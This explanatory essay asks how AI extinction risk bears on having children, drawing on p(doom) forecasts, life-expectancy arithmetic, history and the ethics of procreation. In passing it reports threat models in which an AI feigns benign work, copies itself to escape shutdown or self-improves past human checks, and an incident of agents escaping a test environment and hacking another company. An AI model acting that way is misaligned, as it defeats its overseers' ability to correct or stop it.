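# Having Children Under AI Risk: How Researchers and the Public Reason About Family, Descendants and Extinction

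## The risk, the forecasts and the question about children

Some people who expect advanced artificial intelligence to cause a catastrophe take this into account when deciding whether to have children. Others already have children and wonder how to plan for them. Many who warn the public about AI speak as parents or ask their listeners to think as parents. The subject involves forecasting, moral philosophy, the study of birth rates and the psychology of persuasion. It starts from the claim that machines nobody has yet built might kill everyone, which sounds outlandish to most people when they first hear it.

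### Why some researchers fear extinction and others doubt it

The fear concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking. Engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing its goals line by line, so the goals it ends up with may differ from the ones they wanted. "You don't get what you train for," write Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a passage quoted by The Spectator. Researchers call the problem of giving AI systems the values people intend them to have "alignment," and the worry is that a system could become very powerful before anyone has solved it.

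A powerful system with alien goals might kill people deliberately, because they stood in its way, or incidentally, while pursuing something else. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the blogger Goedecke ranks an engineered pathogen first among the means researchers have proposed, and nuclear war second. Automated laboratories, which companies are now setting up, could help an AI make the pathogen. He argues that people might fail to switch the system off, because an AI able to design a plague could also pretend to be curing cancer or copy itself to another data center. Speed adds to the danger. If an AI helps build a better AI, which then builds a better one still (recursive self-improvement), people may lose the ability to check the results and notice only afterward.

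Goedecke gives two reasons why someone who believes this might still work on AI. A superintelligence powerful enough to end humanity could also save it. The first laboratory to build one might be able to stop all the others, so researchers who distrust their competitors have a reason to hurry.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts the argument, objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to machines. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his case doesn't require such a quantity. GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, he says, later models will be more intelligent again, and at some point they will surpass human beings. That seems enough to answer Pinker's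 objection to the word "intelligence". His point about experiments is stronger, since a machine that must wait for cells to grow cannot remake biology overnight, but it limits how fast a catastrophe could come more than it rules one out.

GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* makes a different complaint, that the mechanism of extinction is vague. It predicts hacking sprees, misuse by governments and even loss of life, but no end to civilization. The charge of vagueness is fair. Goedecke's list names weapons but only sketches the path from today's software to a released plague, and no evidence could refute his last entry (something that human brains are unable to think of).

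Older readers may be skeptical because they have heard similar warnings before. A columnist in The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* recalls hiding under a school desk from Soviet missiles, then being told to fear nuclear winter, then climate change, and says he is not convinced "yet". His record of false alarms is weaker evidence than it feels, because nobody would be left to remember an extinction warning that came true. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour objects that what he calls the extinction fantasy distracts from damage that AI is already doing. Goedecke's answer is that people can worry about more than one thing at a time, which is true of individuals but less obviously true of legislatures and newspapers.

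### What the numbers mean

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which AI kills all or most people, or permanently takes control of the future from them. Extinction is the narrower case in which everyone dies and no one has descendants. The difference matters greatly to families, because people who had lost control of their future might still raise children.

P(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, often stated without a date or a definition. The term began as shop talk, and The Public's Radio's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* still describes it as sort of joking slang. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some who use it mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. The table lists the individual estimates circulating in September 2026,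 from Axios, and two group forecasts from The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Superforecasters are people with a better than average record of prediction.

| Who | Estimate | Event | Date attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom" | None reported |
| Nine expert forecasters, 2023 | 30.5% | AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity | By 2200 |
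| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | None reported |
| Elon Musk, head of SpaceXAI | About 20% | "Doom" | None reported |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | 10–20% | Reported both as "doom" and as extinction | None reported |
| Study with 89 superforecasters and other experts | 0.38% | Extinction caused by AI | By the end of the century |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No figure; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom" | None reported |

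Hinton has little confidence in his own number. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" and reporting a "gut feeling". The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz goes further. She thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but she takes the wide spread of estimates as a sign that everyone is clueless and that the predictions reveal little about the world. She has a point about precision. There are no past superintelligences from which to count disasters, so these figures express degrees of belief rather than observed rates like those in a mortality table. But that uncertainty doesn't justify putting the risk at zero.

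Amodei told CBS News, in *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), that the probability of something bad is very low if developers build AI the right way and very high if they build it the wrong way. On that view, a middling estimate averages two quite different futures and is partly a guess about how people will behave.

A timeline is something else again: a forecast of when AI of a stated ability will exist. The ability in question is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most mental work, although no definition commands agreement. A timeline does not forecast when anyone dies. Take a woman who gives an even chance that AGI will exist by the end of 2030. Suppose she also thinks that AGI would lead to an AI catastrophe one time in five, that half of those catastrophes would kill everyone, and that a fifth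 of the deadly ones would strike before 2030 is out. (All four numbers are invented.) Her probability of extinction by the end of 2030 is then

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01,

or 1%. She can say "quite possibly AGI by 2030" and mean that there is a 99% chance that AI will not have killed everyone by then. What she should expect for a child born today depends on how the rest of the risk falls across later years, which takes a separate calculation.

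Timelines vary a good deal. At the short end, the newsletter writer Zvi wrote in *AI #195* in November 2026 that AIs capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, though they also might not. At the long end, people like Pinker reject the extrapolation behind such dates and so see no reason to expect a general superintelligence on any schedule.

### How the argument reached the public

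In March 2026, interest in the risk of an AI apocalypse seemed to have faded. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described the 2023 open letter in which more than 30,000 people demanded a pause in AI development, and said that everyone had since moved on to using AI for work and for planning children's birthday parties. Then, in July, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, without human instruction.

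On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade" and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees were more concerned.

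Coxon and Hubinger both added a qualification that was less widely repeated. According to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, Hubinger wrote that he thinks the risk from present models is low, but that he fears a superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Coxon told CNN that there is no risk of extinction right now. But in interviews collected in International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he said that colleagues regarded the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity".

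The Irish Times reported a more than 10% chance that all humans would be dead by the next football World Cup, in 2030, and attributed the forecast to an Anthropic whistleblower. This combined two separate statements. Coxon named the end of the decade but gave no probability, and Hubinger gave a probability for the ten years to 2036. If we assume, purely for convenience, that Hubinger's 10% is spread evenly over those years, about four percentage points fall before the end of 2030. An error like this could seriously mislead a couple deciding whether to have a baby.

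The posts spread so fast that even their author was surprised. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported 142 million views on X within about a day and a half, and alarm in both parties in Congress, from Bernie Sanders on the left to Ted Cruz on the right. A Wall Street Journal story, which ran in the Hindustan Times as *America's great AI freakout has begun*, described reactions that same week. Two parents stopped Representative Josh Gottheimer at his daughter's field hockey game to ask what was going on. Soares's publisher told him that he had sold more books on the Wednesday than he usually sells in a week. But an executive coach met about a dozen chief executives that Thursday, and none of them took the threat to humanity seriously. President Trump largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026).

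The Journal's reporters also called the view that AI will lead to extinction a fringe opinion among industry experts. Hubinger's post does not necessarily contradict this, because a person who puts the chance a little above 10% thinks that extinction will probably not happen. The disagreement is over whether the chance is really that high, and whether a chance of that size is tolerable. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, compared the risk to air travel, saying that passengers would hardly board if Boeing's head of safety gave one-in-ten odds that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe.

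Many readers suspected that the warnings were a sales trick. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that might reach $2 trillion, and a product powerful enough to destroy the world can seem valuable. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, makes the most careful version of this charge in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He grants that the risks can be real but argues that the warnings still advertise the technology, "intentional or not".

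The sales theory plausibly describes the effect of such warnings, but it doesn't fit Coxon's motives well. He left Anthropic after four months, and its shares vest only after six. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, and Zvi's November newsletter notes that he pledged to donate his equity. The theory also doesn't explain why Yudkowsky was publishing the same warning in 2008, when there was nothing to sell. Some allies of the Trump administration suggested instead that nonprofits had coordinated Coxon's exit to win regulation. Coxon said that he had consulted others who had left AI companies but had made the decision himself.

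The company's motives are harder to judge. In October Amodei defended Anthropic's record by listing decisions that had cost it money, such as delaying a model. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that the costs were substantial but thought circumstances had forced several of the decisions. Sincerity would settle only part of the matter anyway, because a person can be honest about a gut feeling and still be wrong.

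The argument continued through the autumn. Coxon was due to testify before the New York City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of the large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Anthropic's share sale and the midterm elections followed in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. That figure does not distinguish voters angry about power bills from those afraid of extinction.

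### Where children come in

*Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder, a policy researcher, stopping in the street as she read the posts on her way home from dropping her children off at school. The CNN report, which Vesti.bg published in Bulgarian as *Майките срещу AI*, also mentions the AI researcher David Krueger, who has no children, partly because he fears what will happen if people lose control of AI. In *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*, the podcast host Shapira asked two laid-off Hollywood producers whether it is still a good time to have kids. One of them had already said that she expects AI to kill people but not to wipe everyone out.

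Krueger's choice raises the question of how the risk should affect decisions about having and raising children, and how it does affect them, given how rough the probabilities are. Kinder's shock raises a separate question about whom speakers reach when they describe the danger in terms of children, and whether this moves anyone to act.

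## From a risk estimate to a child's expected years

A probability of catastrophe is hard to weigh against a wish for children because the two have no common unit, though years of life can serve as one. The arithmetic for converting a p(doom) into a child's expected years of life is simple, but the result depends on when the danger falls and whether it ever ends, which people who quote such figures usually leave out.

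### The calculation

Write S(t) for the chance that a child born now is alive at age t. The child has to escape both the ordinary causes of death and an AI catastrophe (here, one that would kill the child). If the two are independent, the chances multiply:

S(t) = chance of escaping ordinary death to age t × chance of no catastrophe by then

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, use the simplest version, with a constant yearly risk m of ordinary death and a constant yearly risk M of extinction:

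S(t) = (1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t

M is the annual hazard, the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The total risk over several years is less than the sum of the annual hazards. For example, a hazard of 1% a year for 18 years gives a total risk of 16.5% rather than 18%, because each year's 1% applies only to the cases in which the catastrophe has not yet happened.

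The child's expected years are the sum of S(t) over all ages. Each year adds the child's chance of living it, so a year with a 90% chance adds 0.9 to the total. The table shows three hypothetical cases for a child who would otherwise live to exactly 80.

| Risk of a catastrophe that kills the child | Annual hazard | Chance of reaching 18 | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% over the first ten years, none afterward | 1.05% | 90% | About 72 |
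| 50% over the first ten years, none afterward | 6.7% | 50% | About 42 |
| The hazard from the top row, continuing for life | 1.05% | 83% | About 54 |

A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years means a yearly hazard h of about 1.05%, since (1 − h)^10 = 0.9. The child's first ten years then add about 9.5 to the sum. The next seventy years count for 0.9 each, adding 63, so the total is a little over 72 expected years.

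The 72 years in this example is an average over nine children in ten who live to 80 and one who dies at about five. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the general rule that the expected loss equals the probability of the event times the average loss if it happens. Here a child loses about 75 years in a catastrophe, and a 10% chance of that is an expected loss of 7.5 years. When all the danger falls in the first decade, each percentage point of risk takes about nine months off the child's expected life.

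Leaving out ordinary deaths makes little difference in rich countries. According to Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019), about 4% of the world's children now die before they turn 15, and in the safest countries only 0.3% do. A 10% risk from AI would be more than thirty times the rate in the safest countries, but still smaller than the 15% risk that a newborn in Niger will die in childhood.

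### Whether the danger ends

The child with the lifelong hazard faces the same risk up to the age of ten as the child in the top row, so the 18-year difference in their expected lifespans comes entirely from the risk after that age. A hazard of 1.05% a year amounts to a 57% chance of catastrophe over eighty years. An estimate of "about 1% a year", if it means every year from now on, therefore gives the child a lower chance of reaching 80 than an estimate of "50%", even though it sounds much calmer.

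There are serious arguments for both patterns. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. The danger is concentrated in the operation, and a patient who survives it is safer than before. If this comparison holds, the top two rows have roughly the right shape. In an earlier paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner consider a less comforting pattern in which AI speeds up economic growth and the extinction hazard rises with consumption unless somebody acts to reduce it.

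A rising hazard can leave childhood fairly safe but make old age unlikely. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every decade. The child's expected years come to about 54, the same as with the constant lifelong hazard, but 96% of children reach 18 and only about one in forty reaches 80. Parents who mainly worry about losing a small child would see these two futures very differently, so it helps to calculate the chance of reaching adulthood as well as the expected years.

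### Outcomes other than death

A death rate doesn't distinguish a year of misery from a year of happiness. Health economists account for the difference by giving each year a weight. Here, 1 is a year of ordinary life as people live it now, 0 is a year no better than not being alive, and a negative number is a year worse than that. The next table keeps the 10% risk from the top row and changes only the survivors' quality of life afterward, using invented weights.

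| What awaits a child who survives the first ten years | Expected years, weighted by quality |
|---|---|
| Ordinary life to 80 | About 72 |
| No job, but every year from 18 on is a quarter better than today's | About 86 |
| People lose control of their future, and every year from 18 on is half as good | About 45 |
| A 1 in 20 chance of 1,400 good years, otherwise ordinary life to 80 | About 132 |
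| A 1 in 20 chance of 1,400 years as bad as ordinary ones are good, otherwise ordinary life to 80 | About 6 |

Some parents who take the risk of extinction seriously also expect that their children will never have a job and may have better lives as a result. If adult life were about 14% better than it is now, that would be enough to offset the 10% risk of early death. Whether it would be better depends largely on how people without wages would get an income and whether the children would miss having work.

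Loss of control, by contrast, can leave people alive but without power, and common survey questions don't separate it from extinction. AI researchers have estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", a single number that covers both outcomes. Treating that whole number as the risk of death in S(t) predicts too many deaths and assumes that every survivor lives as well as people do now. In the table's half-as-good world, the loss in quality of life that this assumption leaves out is larger for the child than the loss from the risk of death.

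The 1,400 years come from Bostrom. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that with it medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, or about 0.07% a year. One divided by 0.0007 is roughly 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

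which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the break-even risk would fall to 33%. For a newborn with 80 years ahead, the 1,400-year version of the sum breaks even at 94%.

The possibility of a very long life affects the expected total more than anything else in this calculation. In the 10% case, a chance of about 1 in 160 that survivors live for 1,400 good years restores the child's expected total to 80. Nobody can tell a 1 in 160 chance of radical life extension from a 1 in 1,600 chance, so the answer depends on a number that no one can estimate. The same goes for the long bad life in the bottom row, where a chance slightly above 1 in 20 makes the total negative.

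Bostrom acknowledges that people don't value years linearly, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. His later models discount future years and let each extra one count for less. At 3%, his medium discount rate, 80 years are worth about 30 undiscounted years and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the extra length adds little and the case for the good future rests mainly on its quality. He also rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, on which living far beyond seventy doesn't make a person significantly better off. His reason is plausible: people who hold this view may be thinking of the illness and loneliness that now come with old age. A parent who holds this view would ignore the 1,400 years and look at the child's chance of reaching seventy.

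Extra wealth offsets less extinction risk than extra health does. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner who thinks additional consumption quickly loses its value tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. A child who will be comfortable anyway would gain little from great wealth compared with the years of life they could lose.

Bostrom's calculations are about when to launch AI, a policy question on which people disagree sharply. The Swedish statistician Haggstrom, who is 58 and wonders whether he will reach 65, thinks Bostrom favors acceleration, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Even by Bostrom's account, the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, who can wait longer. A couple deciding whether to have a baby chooses between a child with the prospects that actually exist and no child. They can't set the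 launch date or pick the 80-year life without AI over the 72-year life with it. How good the child's prospects must be to be fair to the child is a moral question that can't be settled by Bostrom's calculations.

### When half of all children died

In online discussions of AI risk, people often tell worried would-be parents that about half of all children used to die before they were 15, and parents had them anyway. They conclude that even a 50% chance of catastrophe isn't a good reason to stay childless, because by that reasoning nobody should have had children before industrial times.

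The historical claim is well supported. According to Our World in Data, 40% of children in Sweden between 1750 and 1780 died before age 15, as did about 45% in France and about half in Bavaria. Volk and Atkinson, who gathered most of the older estimates, found an average of 49% among hunter-gatherers. They consider their historical figures conservative because families often left no record of a dead infant and small bones decay faster. Couples also had many more than four children on average, yet the population barely grew, which is possible only if a large share of those children died before having their own. In 1950, one child in four worldwide still died in childhood, so the parents of some people now in their seventies faced odds comparable to a fairly pessimistic p(doom).

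For the child, the comparison with past child mortality is reasonably sound. A 50% chance of dying young is the same whether the cause is smallpox or AI. Growiec and Prettner's model supports this, because in it someone who cares only about their own life has no reason to distinguish between the two risks. If anything, the 10% case is better than the past, since 90% of children would grow up.

The comparison holds up much less well for the parents, because their children's deaths were largely separate events. Our World in Data's *How often did parents see their children die?* reports that married women in Bavaria had 5.6 children on average and lost 2.8 of them. Our World in Data (2018) estimates that around 1800 a woman typically had five to seven children, of whom two or three probably died before they were five. Most of those parents could expect some of their children to live. If each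 of six children has an independent 50% chance of surviving, the chance of losing all six is one in 64, or 1.6%. If the whole 50% risk comes from a single catastrophe that would kill them all, that chance is 50%, although the expected number of survivors is still three.

Growiec and Prettner call this difference hedging. Having several children protects a family line against individual deaths but not against human extinction. When a family line's size is constant, their model discounts its future only for the risk of extinction, not for ordinary mortality. They quote the economist Arthur Robson, who wrote of smaller disasters that "a gamble that is idiosyncratic is strictly preferred to one that is aggregate", even when the odds are identical.

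Having several children was a weaker hedge in real families than in the model, which assumes a family line large enough not to die out by bad luck. Siblings shared houses, food and infections, so their deaths were not independent. The English diarist John Evelyn and his wife Mary had eight children and lost seven. A modern family with two children would also be poorly hedged. With a 50% risk of death for each child, it would lose both a quarter of the time even if the deaths were independent. So the objection is stronger when the comparison is with the large families of the past than with the small families people have now.

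The timing of the risk also differs. In the historical sample, 27% of newborns died in their first year and roughly half died before 15. A child who reached a first birthday therefore had about a two in three chance of reaching 15, and the odds kept improving with age. Children could outgrow the worst of that danger, which they can't do if the hazard from AI stays constant or rises.

Parents in the past faced these odds with far less control over births than couples have today, and many did not take them calmly. Evelyn wrote "Here ends the joy of my life" when his first son died at five, and other diaries of the time are just as desolate. The historical record shows that a high risk of early death does not make having children unthinkable. It is much weaker evidence of what people would have done if they had been able to choose, or if they had expected to lose every child on the same day.

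### Errors that change the answer

The most damaging mistake is to treat a p(doom) without a date as a yearly risk. Suppose someone says "10%" and a listener applies it to every year of a child's life. The child's life expectancy is then between nine and ten years, and the chance of reaching 18 is 15%. If the speaker meant 10% over a century, the child's life expectancy is about 77 years, and the chance of reaching 18 is 98%. Only the time horizon differs between the two cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that a single extinction probability can be informative when its time horizon, assumptions and endpoint are clear.

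Surveys don't always specify a time period for the risk. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers each answered one of three versions of a question about extinction or disempowerment, and only one version included a period ("within the next 100 years"). Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of them gave a chance above 10%. Even the 100-year period is longer than a child born now is likely to live, so the finding doesn't directly estimate the risk within that child's lifetime.

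People also mistake a forecast of when AGI will arrive for a date of death, and conclude from "AGI by 2030" that a baby born in 2027 will live for three years. The woman in the earlier example gave an even chance of AGI by the end of 2030, and her estimates implied a 5% risk that AGI would arrive by then and eventually kill everyone. Even if all of that risk fell within her child's first ten years, the child could expect to live about 76 years. Her beliefs don't imply that the child will die at three, although AGI arriving after 2030 would add some risk.

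The third error is to treat one person's estimate as settled, when the individual estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Averages can differ widely even on a single survey question. The researchers' median answer to the undated question about future AI advances was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% for nearly the same question among the audience at a Harvard event, although people who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. If we make the pessimistic assumption that each of these risks falls entirely within the child's first ten years, the child can expect to live about 76 years using the researchers' median, 68 using their mean and 42 using the Harvard median.

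Forecasts that give dates and define the outcome avoid most of this trouble. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median estimate is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the estimates rise to 1%, 5% and 10%, and in both scenarios the risk continues through the century.

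Suppose that every such catastrophe would kill a child born at the start of 2027, that the risk is spread evenly between the forecast dates, and that the last rate continues after 2100. If the child would otherwise live to 80, their life expectancy is about 79 years if progress is slow and about 75 if it is rapid, with a 96% chance of reaching 18 in the rapid case. These figures overstate the danger of death, because most children would survive a disaster that killed one person in ten. They also leave out futures in which people survive but lose control.

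If a couple would make the same decision whether their child's expected lifespan was 42 years or 79, they don't need to agree on p(doom). If their decision would change somewhere in that range, they need to decide whose forecasts they trust and over what period, and they can't settle that by averaging other people's guesses.

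## Whether it is fair to create a life that may be cut short

A child born under a 10% risk from AI may still have a life expectancy of more than 70 years, but that average doesn't settle whether the parents are treating the child fairly. If the catastrophe comes, the child will die young without ever having agreed to the risk. Philosophers have asked for decades what people owe to a child who doesn't exist yet, though they have mostly considered inherited disease, poverty and slavery rather than AI.

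One harsh case is useful for comparing their answers. Suppose a couple can conceive a child who has an even chance of dying at ten, quickly and without pain, in a catastrophe that the couple did not cause and cannot prevent. Otherwise the child will live to 80, and the childhood will be happy either way. The expected lifespan is 45 years, although no such child would die at 45.

### A short life against no life

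In *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024), Julia Wise, a mother who thinks AI may drastically change her children's lives, asks whether it is fair to have children at all. She understands the worry as the idea that parents shouldn't create lives that will end before they reach their potential, which she finds very unintuitive. She argues that it is better for someone to have a reasonably happy life and die early than never to be born. Even if her own children get only another 5, 10 or 20 years, she thinks those years are very worthwhile for them.

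People also asked this question about nuclear war. One woman recounts that in the 1980s, a friend's parents asked their priest whether they could have a child given that risk. The priest said yes, and the friend was born.

In the test case, Wise's argument clearly favors having the child, because ten happy years are enough. But it depends on those years being happy, and she admits that there is no good data on children's happiness, perhaps because their answers are hard to interpret. She relies on research showing a U-shaped curve of happiness by age, with children at one of the high ends, and on her impression that most children are having a pretty good time by the age of one or so. She isn't sure about babies, so she can count on about nine good years for a child who dies at ten, but very little good time for one who dies at eight months.

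Wise and her husband also asked their older children, who said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. This doesn't prove much, because children who enjoy their lives naturally want to have them. They could still think their parents took an unreasonable risk, just as a passenger who gets home safely can be glad of the ride and still object that the driver was drunk.

Wise limits her argument to cases in which the worst outcome is death rather than "some kind of dystopia or torture scenario". She says she hasn't properly thought through the ethics of those outcomes and that anyone undecided should think about them more. This exception is large because even a small chance of a very long and miserable life can cancel most of what a child stands to gain, and her argument about happy short lives doesn't address this risk.

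### The risks that earlier parents took

In *Please Don't Give Up On Having Kids Because Of Climate Change* (2021), Scott Alexander argues that climate change will be very bad but won't end the world. He then supposes a 1% chance that the scientific consensus is wrong and the planet is destroyed. He says he can't answer whether it is fair to bring a child into such a world, but he points out that his readers' parents had children after the Second World War despite a risk of nuclear destruction that was at times probably much higher than 1%. He is grateful that his own parents did, and concludes that a 1% risk of apocalypse is acceptable.

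This argument doesn't extend easily to larger risks. If the danger is of dying at ten instead of 80, the child loses an average of 0.7 years at a 1% risk, seven years at a 10% risk and 35 years at a 50% risk. Yet the survivors of a 50% risk would be just as grateful as the survivors of a 1% risk, and nobody can ask the children who died. To include those children, Alexander would need Wise's premise that a short happy life is good for the person who lives it, and his argument would then depend mostly on that premise. The choices of Cold War parents don't show how much risk they would have accepted either, since many of them probably never put a number on it.

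Alexander also appeals to the high child mortality of the past, but he adds that the survivors had hard lives. Five hundred years ago, he writes, children had a roughly 40% chance of dying of disease before the age of five, and those who survived could expect forced labor, forced marriage or death in a border war. He argues that anyone who thinks well-off Americans shouldn't have children now because of the quality of life those children would have must also think that nobody before 1900 should have had any. He grants that antinatalists, who believe that nobody should ever have children, are "at least consistent".

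This argument easily justifies having a child at a 10% risk from AI. It also comes close to justifying the test case, in which the chance of an early death is somewhat higher than it was in 1500 but the survivors live far better. However, the argument shows only that births in 1500 and births today should be judged alike. Someone who thinks it is unfair to have a child today at a 50% risk can accept that it was also unfair in 1500, without blaming parents who had so little control over births. Alexander's point is that this reply is less attractive when it implies that nearly every birth in history was unfair.

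### Whether the child can be worse off

Wise compares a short life with no life at all, which is the comparison at the center of the non-identity problem, made famous by the philosopher Derek Parfit. M. A. Roberts's *The Nonidentity Problem* (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains how the problem arises from three claims that each seem plausible on their own.

The first claim is that the timing of conception affects which child is born. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, and even a split-second delay would very probably have meant a different sperm. McMahan writes in *Compensation for Wrongful Life* that different gametes are enough to make a different child. So a couple who wait for a safer decade will have a different child, rather than give the same child a safer life. The second claim is that a choice can be bad only if it is bad for someone. The third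 is that a life worth living is not bad for the person who has it, if that person could not otherwise have existed.

Together they imply that the couple in the test case do not wrong their child, even if the child dies at ten, because that child could never have had a safer life. But the same reasoning applies to a case imagined by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave in return for $50,000. If the slave's life is still worth living, and the couple would otherwise have conceived a different child or none, the argument implies that they wrong no one. Almost everyone thinks the couple have done something outrageous, so philosophers have looked for the mistake in the argument.

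A few philosophers deny that the choice is wrong. David Boonin thinks it is permissible as long as the life is worth having. David Heyd goes further, arguing that it makes no sense to compare how well off a person is with how well off they would be if they had never existed. His view would also mean the couple do nothing wrong, but it would rule out Wise's claim that ten years of life are better for the child than never being born. She could still say that the ten years are good for the child who lives them, which is probably all she needs to answer the charge of unfairness.

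Other philosophers, including Parfit, reject the idea that what is bad must be bad for someone. Some add up the well-being of everyone who will ever exist, whoever they turn out to be. On that view, the couple ought to wait if waiting would give them a different child with a safe 80 years. If the only alternative is no child, the 45 expected years count in favor of having one. But the view can also imply that people must have more and more children, and it implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, flourishing one. Parfit called this second implication the repugnant conclusion.

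A different response is that parents can wrong a child without making the child worse off. David Velleman argues that children have a right to be born into good enough circumstances, and that a child does not waive this right by later being glad to be alive. In *Wrongful Life* (2004), David Archard sets out a version of the argument in which a parent violates a child's right by knowingly and avoidably putting her where she "cannot reasonably be expected to enjoy" it. If children have a right to grow up, the test case is borderline, because the parents cannot reasonably expect the child either to grow up or to die. At a 10% risk, they can reasonably expect the child to grow up, so on this version they do not violate the right.

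Bonnie Steinbock's standard is easier for the couple to meet. In *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* (1994), Steinbock and McClamrock conclude that existence itself rarely counts as a harm under the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's strict test, so they rely instead on a principle of parental responsibility. In later work, Steinbock asks whether life holds a reasonable promise of the things that make human lives good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships. A ten-year-old has had all three, though not in their adult forms.

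Parfit objects to such rights on the grounds that parents may be able to assume a waiver from a child who won't regret having been born, much as surgeons assume an unconscious patient's consent. A variation on Kavka's case, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seems more damaging here. Suppose the parents are slaves who cannot escape, so any child they have will be a slave too. If being born a slave violates the child's rights, they violate those rights as surely as the couple with the contract do, yet it seems wrong to condemn the enslaved parents. One explanation is that they are not exploiting anyone. Parents who fear AI are usually in a similar position, because they did not create the danger and gain nothing from it. The comparison offers less reassurance to a parent who is paid to build the systems that he or she believes may kill the child.

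In David Wasserman's view, whether parents wrong a child by creating it depends on how they make the decision. They wrong the child if they never consider the hardships it may face, but not if they weigh those hardships carefully against the good in its life and decide with proper concern for the child. So two couples could have identical children at identical risk, and only the careless couple would have done wrong. This fits how people judge parents, but a conscientious couple can't use it to determine whether to have a child.

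### The asymmetry and Benatar's argument

Most people think it is wrong to create a child whose life will be too miserable to be worth living, but all right not to create a happy one. Jeff McMahan named this pair of beliefs the asymmetry. In Jan Narveson's phrase, morality favors "making people happy" but is neutral about "making happy people".

Taken alone, the asymmetry leaves the couple in the test case free to choose either way. Neither the child who dies at 10 nor the child who lives to 80 is miserable, so there is no reason against having a child, and the happiness of the life is no reason in favor. This changes if the child might have a terrible life. Suppose that one future in twenty is a long dystopia. If misery counts against creating a child and happiness doesn't count for it, the one bad future outweighs the nineteen good ones, however good they are. By the same reasoning, nobody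 should have children even in safe times, since any child might turn out to be miserable. A defender of the asymmetry can reply that the prospect of happiness may offset the risk of misery without creating a duty to have children. That reply allows ordinary people to have children, but it also requires them to estimate how likely the terrible outcomes are, a question Wise set aside.

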